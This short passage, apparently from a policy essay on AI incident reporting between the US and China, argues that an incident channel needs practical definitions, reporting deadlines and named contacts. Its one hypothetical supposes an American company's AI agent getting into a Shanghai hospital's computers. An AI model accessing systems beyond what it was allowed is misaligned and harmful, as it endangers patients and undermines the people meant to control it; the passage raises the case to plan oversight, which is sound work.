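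The incident channel needs more practical definitions. Suppose an American company's AI agent gets into a Shanghai hospital's computers. Officials on both sides would have to know whether that counts as an incident, how soon the Americans must report it, and who will answer the phone, none of which depends on how intelligent the agent was.
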